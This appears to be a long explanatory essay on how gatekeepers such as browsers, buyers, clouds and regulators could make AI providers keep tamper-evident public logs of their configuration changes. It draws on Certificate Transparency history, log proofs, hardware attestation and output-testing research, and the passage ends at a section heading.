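# Who could make AI providers log their configuration changes?

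## What an AI configuration log is and why it needs an enforcer

An AI configuration log is a public record of what an AI service is running. The provider adds an entry whenever it puts a new configuration into use, and outsiders can check that it has not altered or removed earlier entries. The configuration is everything besides the user's input that shapes the answers: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's message), the safety filters, the routing of requests, the tools the model can call and the numerical precision of its arithmetic.

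The idea comes from Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Almost every website certificate is logged today because the major browsers reject unlogged ones. Most AI services have nothing that rejects unlogged configurations, so a provider can choose which changes to log.

### What can change behind a model's name

Customers, journalists and regulators mostly refer to an AI service by its model's name, but a provider can change much of the service without changing that name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes into three layers. The model layer is the weights, including compressed versions of them. The system layer includes prompts, filters, document retrieval, tools, routing and the amount of computation per answer. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot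 and its API, the interface through which other programs call the model. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance frameworks concentrate on the model layer. The name stayed the same in each of the following cases.

- Weights: DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, as Abraham and Bucknall found. One name can also cover two versions at once. With the August update in OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the Chat part of ChatGPT received a new GPT‑5.6 Sol while the Work and Codex products kept the old one.
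- System prompt: on 16 April 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the prompt of its programming tool that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. A later evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic took the line out on 20 April.
- Reasoning effort: in March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in the same tool from high to medium. It reversed the decision in April.
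- Context: from 26 March the tool dropped the model's older reasoning from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug made it do so again at every later turn, and users complained of forgetfulness.
- Safety filters: if an account's recent cybersecurity or biology requests look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra automated checks on every request the account sends to certain models.
- Routing: for callers with approved access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, the model that a short name leads to can change, and it depends on the access each caller has, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.
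- Tools: OpenAI removed Canvas, a side panel for editing text and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026).
- Numerical precision: Together AI, a host (a company that runs models on its own servers for customers, including models developed by others), states that it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4. Groq, another host, serves the same weights and does not disclose the precision.

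The same model weights can behave differently on different hosts, even at the same stated precision. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring business AI systems, recorded scores of 26.12 and 62.25 for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, on two hosts that both used an eight-bit format. These were single runs, and the lower-scoring host accepted at most four images, so input limits may explain more of the gap than arithmetic does. Whatever the cause, customers see the same model name on both hosts even though the service differs substantially.

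Sometimes the advertised model name is wrong. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to everyday questions. It tested 96 endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) on OpenRouter, an aggregator that passes requests to many providers and hosts through one interface. Ninety-two matched the advertised model. One endpoint that claimed to serve Meta's Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4, and its bills showed Gemma 4's token counts (tokens are the units of text by which providers charge). The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the counts. Another endpoint matched the advertised model with its reasoning switched off, and two cases remained unresolved.

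Providers sometimes disclose a change even when the name stays the same. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning default in a dialog inside the product, and OpenAI announced its August update. But users have no single dated list of changes. Anthropic's three changes affected different portions of traffic on different schedules, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that the company at first could not reproduce. A log would have given everyone the date of each change to compare with the complaints. It would not have exposed the bug, because the entry for 26 March would have described the change as Anthropic intended it.

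How much detail a log entry needs is partly a matter of judgement. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose linking each approved model version to where and when it was deployed, and recording the prompts, the settings that govern how the model picks its words, the retrieval and tool set-up, and the safety layers. They do not ask for every low-level setting. The record should be detailed enough for a reviewer to tell whether a configuration change plausibly explains a change in results.

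### How an append-only log works

The log relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. A provider that wants to keep its system prompt secret could therefore log only the hash and show the text to an auditor later. The auditor would hash the text and compare the result with the logged hash.

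Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, a specification for CT, arrange the hashes in what computer scientists call a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring results together in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until a single hash remains, the root. With seven entries the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
                 /        \
             H1-4          H5-7
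            /    \        /    \
         H1-2   H3-4   H5-6    H7
         /  \   /  \   /  \
        H1  H2 H3  H4 H5  H6
```

H3 is the hash of the third entry, and H3-4 is the hash of H3 and H4 joined. The root depends on every entry, so changing any entry changes the root. The log's operator signs the root and publishes it as a signed tree head, a compact summary of the log up to that moment.

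A checker can confirm that entry 4 is in the log without seeing the other six entries. The operator supplies three hashes: H3, H1-2 and H5-7. The checker hashes entry 4 to get H4, joins it with H3 to get H3-4, joins that with H1-2 to get H1-4, and joins that with H5-7. If the result equals the signed root, entry 4 is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof. It stays short as the log grows because each doubling of the log adds only one hash, so twenty hashes are enough for a million entries.

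A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose an auditor kept the signed root from when the log had three entries. That root was the hash of H1-2 and H3. The operator now supplies H3, H4, H1-2 and H5-7. The auditor recomputes the old root from H1-2 and H3, and the new root from all four hashes. If both match the signed roots, the new log begins with the same three entries as the old one.

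A CT log doesn't have to add new entries to the tree immediately. It returns a logging promise for each submission, which is a signed statement that it will add the entry within a set period. This promise is technically called a signed certificate timestamp, and the period is usually 24 hours, according to Certificate Transparency's public guide. Monitors, which anyone can run, then collect the new entries and look for suspicious ones.

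A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. Laurie and colleagues leave that problem outside their specification and treat each log as a trusted third party. Independent witnesses can reduce this risk by comparing the tree heads that different people receive, and transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* points to ready-made software for them. The same article warns that false entries can be logged as easily as true ones, so somebody who understands the entries has to read them. That reader needs a complete copy, because an ordinary log cannot prove that a search has returned every matching entry. For certificates, the natural reader is the web domain's owner, who knows which certificates they asked for, but nobody outside an AI provider has comparable knowledge of the prompts it has written.

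### The entry that was never made

Suppose a provider changes its chatbot's system prompt ten times in three months but logs only nine of the changes. The seventh, an instruction to favour an advertiser's products, runs for two weeks without an entry. Every inclusion and consistency proof still succeeds, all the witnesses see the same signed root, and anyone who looks up those two weeks finds the sixth prompt. A second provider that made only the nine logged changes, on the same dates, would have a log with the same contents, so no test of the log alone can tell the two providers apart.

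*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result in a model where the audited party writes and signs its own records and may omit events but never invents them. If two possible histories leave the same records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, a rule that never errs must answer "undecidable" in both. Signatures and hash chains (records in which each entry contains the hash of the one before) don't change this. Depositing regular summaries of the entries with an independent party doesn't help either, because an omitted event changes none of the summaries.

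In a constructed example from the same work, a firm's AI agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log that passes verification and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway keeps its own list, which shows four. The firm can detect the discrepancy only because the agent does not write the gateway's records. Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

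Builders of such tools acknowledge that the tools don't guarantee complete or honest records. The 2026 design paper for *Agent Flight Recorder*, a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. The design of *AuditWeave* (2026), a similar system for data workflows, assumes honest recording at the moment of capture. *What Makes a Log Transparent?* (Lavagnino, 2026) describes transparency logs as a means of detecting problems, and they can reveal only what someone has entered.

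It is easier to prove that a log is incomplete than that it is complete. If an employee leaks an authentic system prompt and no entry matches it, anyone with a full copy of the log can confirm that an entry is missing. Even a hundred matching prompts would not prove that every prompt was logged.

Outsiders can assemble a rough second record by testing the service, as *Forty Questions* did. Such tests can detect a swapped model but may miss a reworded prompt. Anthropic tested its April prompt line for several weeks before release and saw no regression; the 3% drop appeared only when the company ran a broader set of evaluations afterwards. An outsider with fewer tests and no access to the prompt would have had little chance of noticing. Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a server is running, would be stronger evidence, but the provider has to agree to supply it, and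 one that means to hide a prompt has no reason to do so.

CT faces the same difficulty, since a certificate authority (a company that issues certificates) can also keep a certificate out of the logs. Laurie and colleagues intended in their specification that browsers would eventually refuse such certificates, "effectively forcing" the authorities to log everything. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* describes three roles: a claimant makes a statement, a believer acts on it, and a verifier can catch a false one. With certificates, the claimant is the authority and the believer is the visitor's browser, so an unlogged certificate fails if the browser rejects it. With AI configurations, the believer is a user or a customer's program, which receives an answer but no sign of the configuration behind it, so an unlogged system prompt works as well as a logged one.

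Someone therefore has to penalize providers for unlogged configurations. The enforcer must be a gatekeeper, a party that stands between a provider and its users or revenue, and its penalty is the refusal of whatever is not in the log. Client software on phones and computers could block the connection, and app stores could delist the provider's app. Companies and public bodies that buy AI services could withhold payment. Clouds could drop a model from their catalogues, and aggregators could send requests elsewhere. Regulators could prohibit the service or order another gatekeeper to refuse it. The following sections examine each candidate, beginning with browsers, whose refusals made certificate logging compulsory.

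## How browsers made certificate logging compulsory

A browser accepts a website's certificate only if it comes from an issuer on the browser's trusted list, known as a root store. Most issuers on the list can issue certificates for any website, so an attacker who breaks into one of them can impersonate sites that never used that issuer. In July 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created more than 500 false certificates, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*. Attackers then used false certificates to intercept traffic from Iran, including traffic to Google.

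Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, but they still could not see what the remaining issuers were signing. Google opened the first public log in March 2013 and filled it with certificates that its web crawler had found. Five more years passed before a major browser blocked unlogged certificates from every issuer.

### Enforcement in stages

Google's first penalty for unlogged certificates was mild. Chrome used to display a company's legal name beside the web address if its website had an extended-validation certificate, which an issuer grants after extra checks on the company. From January 2015, Chrome removed the name if the certificate was not logged, though the site still loaded. Google had announced the plan in September 2013, but *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) found that most issuers did not start putting logging promises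 into these certificates until the month before the deadline. A few continued to leave them out. Verizon Cybertrust issued 8,556 extended-validation certificates between January 2015 and July 2018, and 8,550 contained no promise.

Symantec was the first issuer to have its unlogged certificates rejected outright. In 2015 Google found that Symantec had created a certificate for google.com without permission, and Symantec admitted to 23 such test certificates across five organisations. Sleevi (2015) reported in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google's engineers found several more in the logs within minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, and Chrome began rejecting unlogged ones that September. After the logs revealed thousands of improper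 certificates, all the major platforms stopped trusting the company.

In October 2016, *Announcement* (Sleevi, 2016) extended the requirement to all publicly trusted issuers, with a deadline of October 2017. In April 2017, Google Chrome's developers moved the deadline to April 2018 to make the rule work for other browsers and to give log operators, server developers and large organisations more time to prepare.

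In late July 2018, Chrome 68 began blocking sites with unlogged certificates issued after 30 April, showing visitors a full-page warning. Older certificates remained exempt until they expired. This spared existing websites but left a loophole, since an issuer could put a false, earlier date on a certificate. The logs had already exposed backdating by one issuer, WoSign.

Apple followed within months. *Apple Program Updates* (Spann and Basile, 2018) gave 15 October 2018 as the date after which new certificates had to comply. Apple applies its policy to all its platforms, so the rule covers more than Safari.

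Firefox took six years longer to require logging. Stark and colleagues reported that a fault that slowed connections had delayed its trial version for over a year, and that some of its developers doubted that the security benefit justified the work. In February 2025, Keeler (2025) announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* that version 135 would reject unlogged certificates. Keeler largely agreed with critics who found CT complicated for the security it delivers, but noted that a browser can ignore the hash tree and check only the signed promises. Firefox takes its list of trusted logs from Google. By then, any site that worked in Chrome and Safari should also have worked in Firefox, so Mozilla risked little by requiring logging too.

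Firefox for Android followed in version 145, according to Mozilla's developer page on Certificate Transparency. In November 2025, a user reported in Mozilla's Bugzilla (*CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent*) that a test site with no logging promises still loaded in that version. Mozilla had not confirmed the report at that point.

### The dispute over hidden names

A log entry reveals every hostname the certificate covers. Some organisations would prefer to hide the names of internal servers or of websites for unannounced products, so a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, drafted a redacted format. A certificate for secretserver.secretdivision.example.com could appear in the log as ?.?.example.com. The domain's owner would still learn that somebody had issued a certificate under example.com, but outsiders would not learn the server's name.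 Chrome's developers objected, and the working group moved redaction into a separate document that it had not adopted.

Symantec offered redaction to its customers anyway. In September 2016, according to Ayer's *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate*, Chrome users who visited a public Chase Bank website about card rewards saw a warning that their connection was not private, because the bank had chosen the redacted option. United Airlines had made the same choice but replaced its certificates in time. Ayer found redacted certificates on other sites that were probably public, at companies including Amazon, FedEx and Goldman Sachs. Symantec's instructions recommended full names for public sites, but mentioned only later, and only as a possibility, that redaction could trigger browser warnings.

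The problem affected few users, but it persisted. CT failures fell from 1.2% of all certificate errors in Chrome in early September 2016 to 0.3% by mid-October. Nearly two years later, redacted names still caused the failures at eight of the ten websites with the most CT errors.

Google never agreed to let names be redacted in the logs. Chromium's page on Certificate Transparency argues that attackers and untrustworthy issuers could use redaction to hide dangerous certificates. It suggests other ways to keep a name private. A company can buy a wildcard certificate, which covers every name of the form *.internal.example.com without revealing any of them. It can also use a private issuer that only its own devices trust, or set those devices to accept unlogged certificates from a public issuer.

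Symantec decided for itself what counted as a log entry, and its customers' websites failed. A similar dispute could arise over AI providers that log only the hashes of their system prompts, so a gatekeeper has to decide in advance whether a hash alone counts as an entry.

### Refusing a certificate and forbidding it

For most of this history, Google did not forbid issuers to create unlogged certificates, but Chrome would not trust them by default. Sleevi confirmed this in 2016 when an employee of Entrust, an issuer, asked about it. A company could therefore buy an unlogged certificate for its internal servers and set its own computers to accept it.

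Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) ended that freedom. Since 15 June 2026, every issuer in Chrome's root store has had to log each precertificate in at least one recognized log before issuing the certificate. A precertificate is a near-final version that the issuer sends to the logs to collect their promises. Google still only recommends logging the final certificate. On 1 June, DigiCert, a large issuer, stopped letting customers opt out of logging.

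When somebody uses an unlogged certificate, the browser automatically refuses it, and the issuer loses the value of that certificate. A prohibition on unlogged certificates goes further because it governs the issuer's conduct, so the issuer is in breach even if no browser ever encounters the certificate. The issuer must publish an incident report, and Google can restrict its certificates or remove it from the root store, which would end most of its business. When GoDaddy made a logging mistake before the prohibition, SSLMate noted that it counted as a technical problem and required no public report.

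The prohibition carries a heavier penalty than the browser's check but is harder to apply. Google has to learn of the unlogged certificate, which is difficult if it is used on a company's internal network, and then judges each incident individually. The browser's check needs no investigation, but it depends on up-to-date software. Under the *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, Chrome stops enforcing CT if its list of logs is more than 70 days old. Security engineers call this failing open, meaning that the browser accepts certificates when it cannot check them properly.

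The two rules also set different standards. Chrome requires at least two logging promises from different log operators, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days, so a certificate with a single log entry satisfies the prohibition but fails in Chrome.

Google is planning a type of certificate that cannot exist outside a log. Today an issuer signs a certificate and a log records it. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (DeBlasio, 2025) describes a new design in which the issuer first adds an entry to its own log and then signs a summary of the log. The certificate a website presents is mostly a proof that its entry is in the log. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) schedules the first public certificates of this kind for early 2027. AI services do not depend on a log in this way.

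### How well enforcement worked

Stark and colleagues provide most of the evidence on the effects of enforcement. Six of the eight authors worked at Google and one at Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites for their owners. Both firms had invested heavily in CT. The researchers had data that outsiders lacked, including statistics from Chrome, which had over two billion installations, and error reports from users who had agreed to send them. They also examined the contents of 36 logs and Google's web crawler records for three lists of websites. Two researchers classified 75 help-forum threads about CT errors.

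In the week ending 1 February 2018, 63.2% of secure connections met Chrome's logging rules. Only 15% of connections were at risk of any penalty, so most of this logging went beyond what Chrome required at the time. Some of it was preparation for the coming deadline. GlobalSign, for example, began attaching promises to all its certificates in late 2017.

Cloudflare accounted for much of the rest. It logged every certificate it served, although no browser required this for most of them. Among the 10,000 most popular websites, 42.4% of those that complied used certificates Cloudflare had obtained for them, and 26.8% used Symantec certificates, which Chrome did require to be logged. These categories overlap, and they give only possible reasons for a site's compliance. Still, one company's voluntary decision evidently covered a large part of the popular web without the website owners having to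 do anything.

Blocking then led to nearly full compliance where Chrome required logging. In the week ending 2 September 2018, Chrome required it for 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. The failures were about 0.2% of all connections. Google's gradual approach helped keep failures low, because issuers found many of their mistakes while few certificates were affected.

Users who did see a warning often ignored it. In one week of July 2018, they clicked through 47.8% of CT warnings, compared with 28.0% of all certificate warnings that Chrome let them bypass. In 14 of the 75 forum threads, users had tried another browser or intended to stop using Chrome for at least some sites. Many of those threads concerned a 2016 bug that produced false warnings, and people who post on a help forum are not typical users, so the share is not a good estimate of how common switching was. But the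 threads do show that a browser risks losing users if it enforces a rule before its competitors do.

The check itself cost users almost no time. The median was 1.1 milliseconds, compared with 14 milliseconds for validating the certificate.

### Five questions for any gatekeeper

Browsers succeeded under conditions that other gatekeepers may not share. Five questions help to show how far a candidate resembles a browser.

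1. How much of the provider's business passes through the gatekeeper? Hardenize (2021) observed that issuers had no technical obligation to log, but that Chrome's market share made logging effectively compulsory. The pressure was even greater than that share suggests. A website cannot choose its visitors' browsers, so a certificate that fails in one major browser is of little use to a public site. An AI provider can lose one customer and keep serving the others.

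2. Can the gatekeeper check cheaply at the moment of use? The logging promises usually arrive inside the certificate, and the browser only has to verify a few signatures. A gatekeeper for AI services would first have to make providers send comparable evidence with their answers.

3. Can it do without what it refuses? One issuer's certificate does the same job as another's. Chromium's page on Certificate Transparency simply advises website owners to find a new issuer if theirs does not support logging. A frontier model has few substitutes. A company that has built its software around one model may have to rewrite prompts and repeat months of testing to replace it, and the replacement may do the work less well.

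4. Do its interests favour refusing? Improper certificates had put Google's own domains and users at risk in both 2011 and 2015, so the company gained directly from logging. It also had to pay for the engineering and risk annoying its users. A cloud company that takes a share of an AI provider's sales would lose income whenever it refused a model.

5. Can users go around it? Chrome's users could click through the warning or open another browser. That weakened their protection against attackers, but it did little for issuers, because no bank wants a certificate that turns away half its visitors. Apple's rule and later Firefox's also left users fewer browsers to switch to. With an AI service, a customer whom one intermediary refuses may be able to buy the same model directly from its developer.

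### A simple model of compliance

The provider's side of these questions can be put into a rough formula. A provider has a financial reason to log when

q × s × R > C

Here q is the chance that a gatekeeper carries out its refusal, which depends partly on whether it notices the missing entry. R is the provider's yearly revenue, and s is the share of that revenue the refusal would affect. C is the yearly cost of logging, including staff time, delays and whatever competitors learn from the entries.

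The gatekeeper refuses when the logging rule is worth more to it than the service it would lose. If the provider can see that the gatekeeper needs the service more than the rule, it won't expect the gatekeeper to carry out its threat, and q will be close to zero.

The formula somewhat overstates the pressure, because a provider that loses revenue also saves the cost of serving those customers. It leaves out reputation and legal penalties. It also treats logging as all or nothing, but a provider can log most changes and omit an embarrassing one. For a single change, C is the cost of disclosing it and q is the chance that the gatekeeper catches its omission.

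The budget of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, gives an idea of C for certificates. Let's Encrypt served 500 million domains in 2025 on a total budget of $4.5 million, or less than one cent per domain. It also runs its own logs (Transparency.dev, *Shining a new light on Certificate Transparency*, 2024). Other log operators bear some of the cost of recording its certificates, but $4.5 million is still a generous estimate of what an issuer spends on logging, since it covers all other expenses too.

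The table applies the model to an imaginary issuer facing a major browser, and to an imaginary AI provider facing one business customer that spends $2 million a year. All the figures except the $4.5 million are invented.

| | Issuer and browser | AI provider and one customer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's yearly revenue (R) | $50 million | $20 billion |
| Share of revenue exposed (s) | 60% | 0.01% |
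| Chance of refusal (q) | 95% | 10% |
| Expected loss (q × s × R) | $28.5 million | $0.2 million |
| Yearly cost of logging (C) | $4.5 million | $5 million |
| Value of the rule to the gatekeeper | $10 million | $0.3 million |
| Gatekeeper's loss if it refuses | $1 million | $3 million |

The issuer logs because it expects to lose over six times as much by not logging as logging costs. It would log even if the browser refused unlogged certificates only one time in six. The high value of q is realistic because the check is automatic. In April 2021, just after Apple began requiring three logging promises, GlobalSign issued some certificates with only two, and connections using them failed (GlobalSign, *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy*, 2021). Refusing is also practical for the browser, because the affected websites can get certificates from other issuers.

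The AI provider does not log, because its expected loss from not logging is a small fraction of the cost of logging. The 10% chance of refusal may even be too high, since the customer would lose more by leaving than it would gain from the rule.

If the customer then finds a good substitute, leaving would cost it only $0.1 million. Refusal would then make sense for the customer, and q could rise to 100%. The provider would still lose only $2 million, less than the $5 million it would spend on logging. Three such customers acting together would change its decision if each was certain to leave. If each had only a 10% chance of leaving, it would take more than 25.

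## Specifying the check and the penalty

Unlike a website, which gives the browser its certificate to check, an AI provider never hands over its configuration. The gatekeeper therefore has to check both that the log holds a valid entry for the configuration the provider names and that this configuration is the one running. Only the second check can expose the unlogged advertising prompt in the first section's example, because the provider could pass the first by continuing to name the entry for the previous prompt.

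### Naming a configuration

The check is mostly signature verification. The provider would send a short identifier with each answer, such as the hash of the log entry, along with the log's signed promise. The gatekeeper would verify the promise with the log's public key, which takes browsers about a millisecond. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar system for AI pipelines, in which a component runs only if its signed description passes a signature check and a policy check. That system logs the description after the checks, whereas a binding configuration log would need the entry to exist before them.

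Existing identifiers, such as the system_fingerprint field in OpenAI's API, are inadequate. OpenAI says this field identifies the back-end configuration behind an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt with the same settings for two months and collected 69,600 values under six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values, and the most common value never exceeded 18.8% of a name's total. This was true even of dated model names, which developers treat as fixed. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the field means, so outsiders cannot tell whether a new value reflects a new prompt or just a different server. A useful identifier would change only when the provider changes something that belongs in a log entry.

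Several authors have proposed attaching a record to each answer, and this record could carry the identifier and the promise. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, calls it a route receipt and proposes that it include facts such as the model version, the tools used and any switch to a backup model. In April 2026 Schmalbach checked the documentation of eight platforms and found only parts of such a receipt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon reported which service tier had handled a request, and OpenRouter named the model that answered after a switch to a backup.

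*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft internet standard, goes further by having protected hardware sign hashes of the weights, the request and the response. But it has no separate field for the system prompt or the filters. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) adds the numerical precision and the version of the serving software. It calls ordinary server logs "self-certifying" because the company that writes them also controls the system that could alter them.

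### Four kinds of evidence about what is running

A gatekeeper can draw on four kinds of evidence for the second half of the check.

| Evidence | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Changes to the software and files that the hardware measures | Components on other servers; tampering by someone with physical access | A little speed, much engineering; the provider must take part |
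| Signed statement with liability | Nothing directly, but it makes a lie punishable | Lies that nobody exposes | Little to produce; the provider must accept the liability |
| Statistical tests of outputs | Many changes to weights and some to prompts | Small, brief or narrowly targeted changes | Cents or dollars per endpoint; no cooperation needed |
| Inspection by an auditor | Prompts, filters and routing rules, including those for a few users | Changes between visits; records the provider withholds | Skilled staff time; the provider must give access |

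In attestation, a server's processor hashes the software and settings as they load at startup, producing a hash called a measurement. The gatekeeper sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the measurement, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old reply. The gatekeeper then compares the measurement with a list of approved ones. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, on an up-to-date list and on trust in the manufacturer. The configuration log could supply the list, and a measurement without a log entry would then fail the check.

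The weights often load separately from the measured software. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) deals with this by fixing the weights' expected hashes inside the measured software, which won't start the model if the files differ. A provider could do the same for its system prompt and filters. If the measured program fetches its prompt from a database, the provider can change the prompt without changing the measurement. The measurement is therefore of little use until someone has read the program's code.

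The gatekeeper also needs to know that its own requests reach the attested server. In *OpenPcc* (2026), a prototype for private AI services, the user's software checks the attestation, then encrypts the prompt with a key that only that server can use. Apple and WhatsApp already use similar checks for some AI features.

The loss of speed is modest when the system is well configured. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work for Confidential.ai, measured a 1–3% loss of throughput with a well-configured system and 30–40% with stock settings. On NVIDIA's older H100 chips, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a loss of 4–8%. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reported in September that none of four large vendors (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon) offered attestation through its model API. Ansari thinks they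 could within two or three years and attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology.

A more serious problem is that the provider may own the servers. SecurityWeek reported on an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. With such keys, an attacker can run an AI model outside the protected hardware and still pass attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server. Few outsiders have that, but a provider that owns its servers does, and a configuration log has to guard against the provider. Attestation is therefore more convincing when a different company runs the hardware.

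A signed statement can cover what the hardware doesn't measure. The provider might declare that every request to an endpoint in May ran under entries 40 to 43, and accept a penalty if that proves false. According to Ansari, Anthropic and Google already sign the reasoning their models return, so that their own systems can recognise it later. A signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true, so the penalty has to make lying unprofitable. If hiding a change is worth $1 million to the provider and the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty must exceed $20 million. Refunding one customer's monthly fee would rarely be enough.

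Output tests raise the chance of exposure and cost little. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first tokens. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would cost $0.14 per endpoint a year. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint a year. When they asked providers about some of the early ones, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

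The method has two practical limits. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned probabilities, and a provider can recognise or refuse the queries. During the study, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token tests there.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes without using output probabilities. They look for prompts to which a model is about equally likely to respond with either of two first words, because even a tiny change in the weights can then shift the output towards one of them. Hourly testing costs about $2.20 per endpoint a year at the same prices. In a 23-day live trial, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the name of one Mistral model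 had been redirected to a different model. The other seven had no confirmed explanation. With a configuration log, testers could look for an entry matching each change.

System prompts complicate tests that compare a service with a known model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that adding system prompts led two text-based tests to report a swapped model in 67% and 53% of cases where the model was genuine. Their own test, which observes which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, reduced false alarms to 7%. This makes it clearly better for detecting swapped models, but a test that ignores prompts will miss an unlogged prompt, which is one of the things a configuration log is meant to expose.

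Tests also detect some changes better than others. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses 200 requests and costs under $0.16. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When simulated hosts answered a tenth of requests with another model, the test caught them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It also flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with longer ones. But it passed hosts that had compressed the weights to four bits, at least on short answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) likewise found that how easily a test can detect lower precision depends on the prompts and the model. The API-TAIL test also needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

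Even with a low false-alarm rate, the share of unexplained alarms that are false grows as providers log more of their changes. If a gatekeeper tests 50 endpoints every week and 1% of tests raise a false alarm, it will see 50 × 52 × 0.01 = 26 false alarms a year. At the rate the 2025 study found, the same endpoints would actually change about 43 times a year. If providers log 39 of those changes, only four genuine alarms will lack a matching entry, and the false ones will outnumber them by more than six to one.

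Repeating the test after each alarm would cut false alarms to about one every four years if the two tests' errors were independent. They may not be, because a quirk of one endpoint could cause a false alarm in both tests. An alarm is therefore a good reason to question the provider, but not to cut it off automatically.

An auditor can inspect things that tests can't reach, such as a filter that applies to a few hundred accounts. The deployment records that Ojewale and colleagues recommend would also show whether a disputed answer came from a small pilot, a partial rollout or the full release. But findings go out of date. As Ristea and Mavroudis point out, an auditor who certifies a service today cannot tell from its name whether the same service is running next month.

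The advertising prompt ran for two weeks. An auditor who visits on four random days a year and looks only at what is live has about a 14% chance of finding it. Deployment records would cover the whole year, but the provider keeps them and could leave the prompt out. Secrecy is less of an obstacle for weights, because *IMMACULATE* (2026) lets an auditor check for a swapped model or lower precision without seeing the weights. It assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of queries, so it doesn't cover a change made for only a few users.

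Attestation and auditing each make up for some of the other's limitations. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes attested hashes of the model and of the rules that steer its output, a tamper-evident log of changes to those rules, and authorised auditors who compare the running set-up with the declared policy. Hardware attestation would reveal changes made between audits, and the auditors would know what the hashes represent.

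### Matching the refusal to the evidence

An automatic refusal gives the provider no chance to explain, so it needs evidence that is almost never wrong. Signature checks and attestation can meet that standard. People can act on weaker evidence because they can hear the provider's explanation first.

| Gatekeeper | Refusal | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software on a phone or computer | Blocks the connection | Logging promise and attestation, before it sends the prompt |
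| Company gateway or aggregator | Sends the request elsewhere | Logging promise and attestation or a signed statement; output tests when choosing providers |
| Business or public buyer | Withholds payment | Signed statements, output tests and audit reports |
| App store or cloud marketplace | Delists the product | Audit reports, or test results that the provider cannot explain |
| Regulator | Prohibits the service or orders others to refuse it | Inspection, with legal power to demand records |

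The size of the penalty affects whether anyone will impose it. A cloud company is unlikely to delist a popular model over one late entry, so q in the compliance formula would be close to zero. A buyer's threat to withhold 5% of a month's fee for each missing entry is smaller but more believable.

### When the check cannot be completed

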